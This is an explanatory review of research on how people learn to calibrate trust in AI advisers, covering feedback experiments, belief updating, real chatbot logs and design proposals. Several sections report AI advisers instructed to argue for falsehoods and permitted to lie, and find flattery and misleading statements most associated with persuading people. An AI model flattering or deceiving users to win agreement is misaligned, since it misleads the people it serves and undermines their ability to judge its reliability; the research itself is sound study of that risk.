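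Feedback can help people tell an AI's correct answers from its wrong ones when each answer also carries a useful cue. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people judged across 50 trials whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's stated confidence could help people judge its answers. They learned after each judgement whether they were right.

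When higher confidence meant higher accuracy, people accepted 72 per cent of right answers in the first ten trials and 90 per cent in the last ten, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48 to 18 per cent. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, d′ still rose from about −0.4 to 1.0, but 44 per cent of people never learned to do much better than chance. The confidence scores were unrealistically informative, since an ideal judge using them could have been right 97 per cent of the time.

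### What experience needs

The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit HATEM's view that users learn by comparing what they expected with what happened, because people who had the same kind of conversations without learning the outcomes did not adjust their reliance. Carter and colleagues told participants the right answer after every ship picture they classified. HATEM's claim that experience improves calibration is therefore supported only where users find out what was right, and most chatbot users don't find out promptly.

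Even when people quickly learn whether an AI was right, their stated beliefs about it often do not change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, people learned whether the AI was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases, the estimate did not change.

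That need not mean that they learned nothing. The researchers compare people with an ideal learner who starts by expecting an accuracy of $p_0$ and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen $S$ answers. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the learner should expect an accuracy of

$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

If $p_0$ is 70 per cent and $S$ is 10, one right answer raises the estimate only to 72.7 per cent, and someone who thinks in round numbers will still say 70. One wrong answer lowers it to 63.6 per cent, which is easier to notice. The data fit this pattern in one respect, since people were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they had expected. But Biswas and colleagues stress that one can't tell from an unchanged estimate whether the person's belief stayed the same.

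By the same formula, this learner would still expect the AI to be right half the time after four wrong answers in a row, whereas a learner with a weak starting belief ($S = 2$) would expect it to be right only 23 per cent of the time. Firm initial trust could therefore help explain why 61 per cent of people in Jones's Experiment 1 gave in to an AI that had just been wrong four times. It can't be the whole explanation, because those people's ratings of the AI's reliability had fallen further than their reliance on it, to only 2.5 out of 7.

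### Resisting an answer without doubting the adviser

People without feedback noticed some of the AI's errors. The first four conversations of Experiment 3 covered questions they felt sure about. Those who disagreed with the AI accepted 81 per cent of its right answers and 48 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.9.

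This advantage for the truth depended on how confident participants were in their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record did not determine whether it was telling the truth. The AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it if the participant was 90 per cent confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive at 50 per cent. Confidence is poor protection, however, because 45 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where the truth has less of an advantage.

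True one-line hints were no more persuasive than false ones, so something in the conversations must have exposed the false answers. Sometimes the AI exposed them by abandoning its position, which it did in 8 per cent of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer and in only 1 of the 1,467 where it defended a true one. Almost half of these reversals concerned one puzzle, about sourdough that doubles every day, whose wrong answer is hard to defend for long.

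People who resisted an AI's wrong answers did not become more suspicious of it afterwards. The researchers suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. In Experiment 2, people rated the always-wrong AI as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they gave in to both equally often.

### Flattery

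Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with persuading people. The researchers had GPT-5.5 label the conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and false statements. In disagreements, an AI's odds of persuading someone were 1.83 times as high when it flattered them, with other features held constant. If an AI succeeded 70 per cent of the time without flattery, that would correspond to about 81 per cent with it. Misleading statements had the second-strongest association, with odds 1.58 times as high.

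Success might also lead to flattery, since it is natural to compliment someone who is coming round to your view. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the AI's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun. Flattery still predicted success, but it was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. It was also not essential, since GPT-5 won most of its disagreements on the same questions while flattering people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5.

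If flattery does persuade users, they learn less from experience about how much to trust a system, because compliments don't indicate whether an answer is correct. Models trained to be warm have even been less accurate.

### AI and human advisers

In Experiment 4, people ended up with the answer assigned to their adviser in 83 per cent of conversations with the AI and 65 per cent of those with a human. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83 per cent for the AI and 50 per cent for the humans.

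The paper describes this as greater trust in AI, but participants were told only that they would talk to "an advisor". Of those who talked to the AI, 94 per cent recognised it as one, but 53 per cent of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. Believing this made little difference to whether participants gave in. The quality of the arguments is a more likely explanation. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics in 59 per cent of conversations, compared with 13 per cent for humans. Even when defending the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, while the AI did so in about 5 per cent.

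The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and they often had to argue against the answer they had chosen themselves. A doctor or physicist might have done much better. The advisers' poor explanations may also be why a perfect record helped them so little (51 against 45 per cent), since a muddled argument gives people reason to think the adviser was lucky.

### How far the results reach

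An adviser that is always wrong is useful in an experiment because it gives people the strongest possible evidence against it. But it is a poor model of ordinary chatbots, which are right more often and usually make mistakes without being told to mislead. Arguing for an assigned falsehood may have made the model contradict itself more than it would after an ordinary mistake. Or it may have made the model more persuasive, since the instructions told it to build rapport and allowed it to lie.

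All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from the first three experiments, which used students from one American university. The participants in Experiment 4 were American adults recruited online, but they all received feedback. Nobody in the experiments earned more for correct answers. Participants had only five short conversations in one session, so the results can't show what happens over months, when people might slowly notice a pattern of errors or stop looking for one.

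### When users question an answer

Records of real conversations cover more natural use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations come from two collections that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. About three quarters of the users' replies engaged with something that could be checked. In 28.7 per cent of these, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on without visibly objecting.

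The task predicted users' reactions better than the answer's wording did, although neither predicted them well. The study singled out the tenth of longer conversations in which users questioned the answers most. This group included 14.0 per cent of conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2 per cent of those about writing. Feedback may explain the difference, since a faulty command soon produces an error message and a weak paragraph doesn't, but the study didn't test this.

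Users were slightly more likely to question an answer if it expressed uncertainty. Relative to carrying on, they were 1.10 times as likely to ask for support after such an answer and 1.04 times as likely to dispute it. The associations were stronger when the AI refused to answer part of a request, at 1.83 for asking for support and 2.09 for disputing the answer.

Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. Most of this gap arose because some users were sceptical throughout a conversation. Within a conversation, the estimated effect of one objection on the chance of another ranged from slightly negative to about 8 percentage points, depending on the method. A single doubt seldom seems to make people much warier for the rest of a conversation, which is consistent with how Jones's participants behaved without feedback.

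The records don't include whether the answers were correct, so it's unclear whether users questioned the right answers. A user who carried on may have believed the answer, checked it on another website or decided to ignore it. Someone who spotted an error and left without replying doesn't appear in the data. A language model labelled the objections, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

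### Managing trust over time

Frameworks for long-term use treat trust as something to maintain throughout, not just at the start. One of them, *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2025), divides a human-AI team's work into rounds. In each round, the people, the technology and the setting affect trust and how the team works, which in turn affect the result. That result then shapes trust in the next round. For example, an AI that monitors a telescope may alert a person to a reading it can't identify. The round ends when the person has dealt with the alert and told the AI what the reading was.

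McGrath and colleagues propose a framework for building calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. They expect explanations and close monitoring to matter more early on than later. They did not test the framework, but it identifies when a team should review its trust. It also assumes that each round ends with feedback, an assumption that Jones's results make important. Without that feedback, a team that monitors its AI less over time may be getting used to the system without having learned whether it deserves trust.

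Jones and colleagues point out that outside an experiment, feedback may arrive late, have several possible explanations or never come. Designers could address each problem in a different way, but the experiments here don't test such remedies.

When the outcome arrives late, a product could save its prediction and later show it beside the result, such as an estimated household electricity bill beside the actual one. It should keep separate records for different kinds of question, because a single overall score would encourage the blanket trust that misled people in Experiment 3. It should also follow up on a random selection of answers, since users mostly hear about errors that cause visible trouble. The selection can't be too small. If an assistant is right nine times in ten and users learn the outcome of one answer in ten, they will see only about one confirmed error per 100 answers.

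When an outcome has many causes, the product could check parts of the advice rather than judge it by the outcome. A rejected job application is weak evidence of whether the assistant's advice was good, but the product could check the assistant's list of the job's requirements against the employer's advertisement.

When users can't check an answer in time to help, the product could show how the assistant did on similar questions with known answers, such as past cases that specialists have settled. This helps only if the questions are in fact similar. A question about a quarrel between friends may have no agreed answer to compare with, and the product should show that instead of a score.

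Whatever the feedback method, users need a source other than the assistant to check whether an answer was right. If a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that produced the answer and may be wrong for the same reason.
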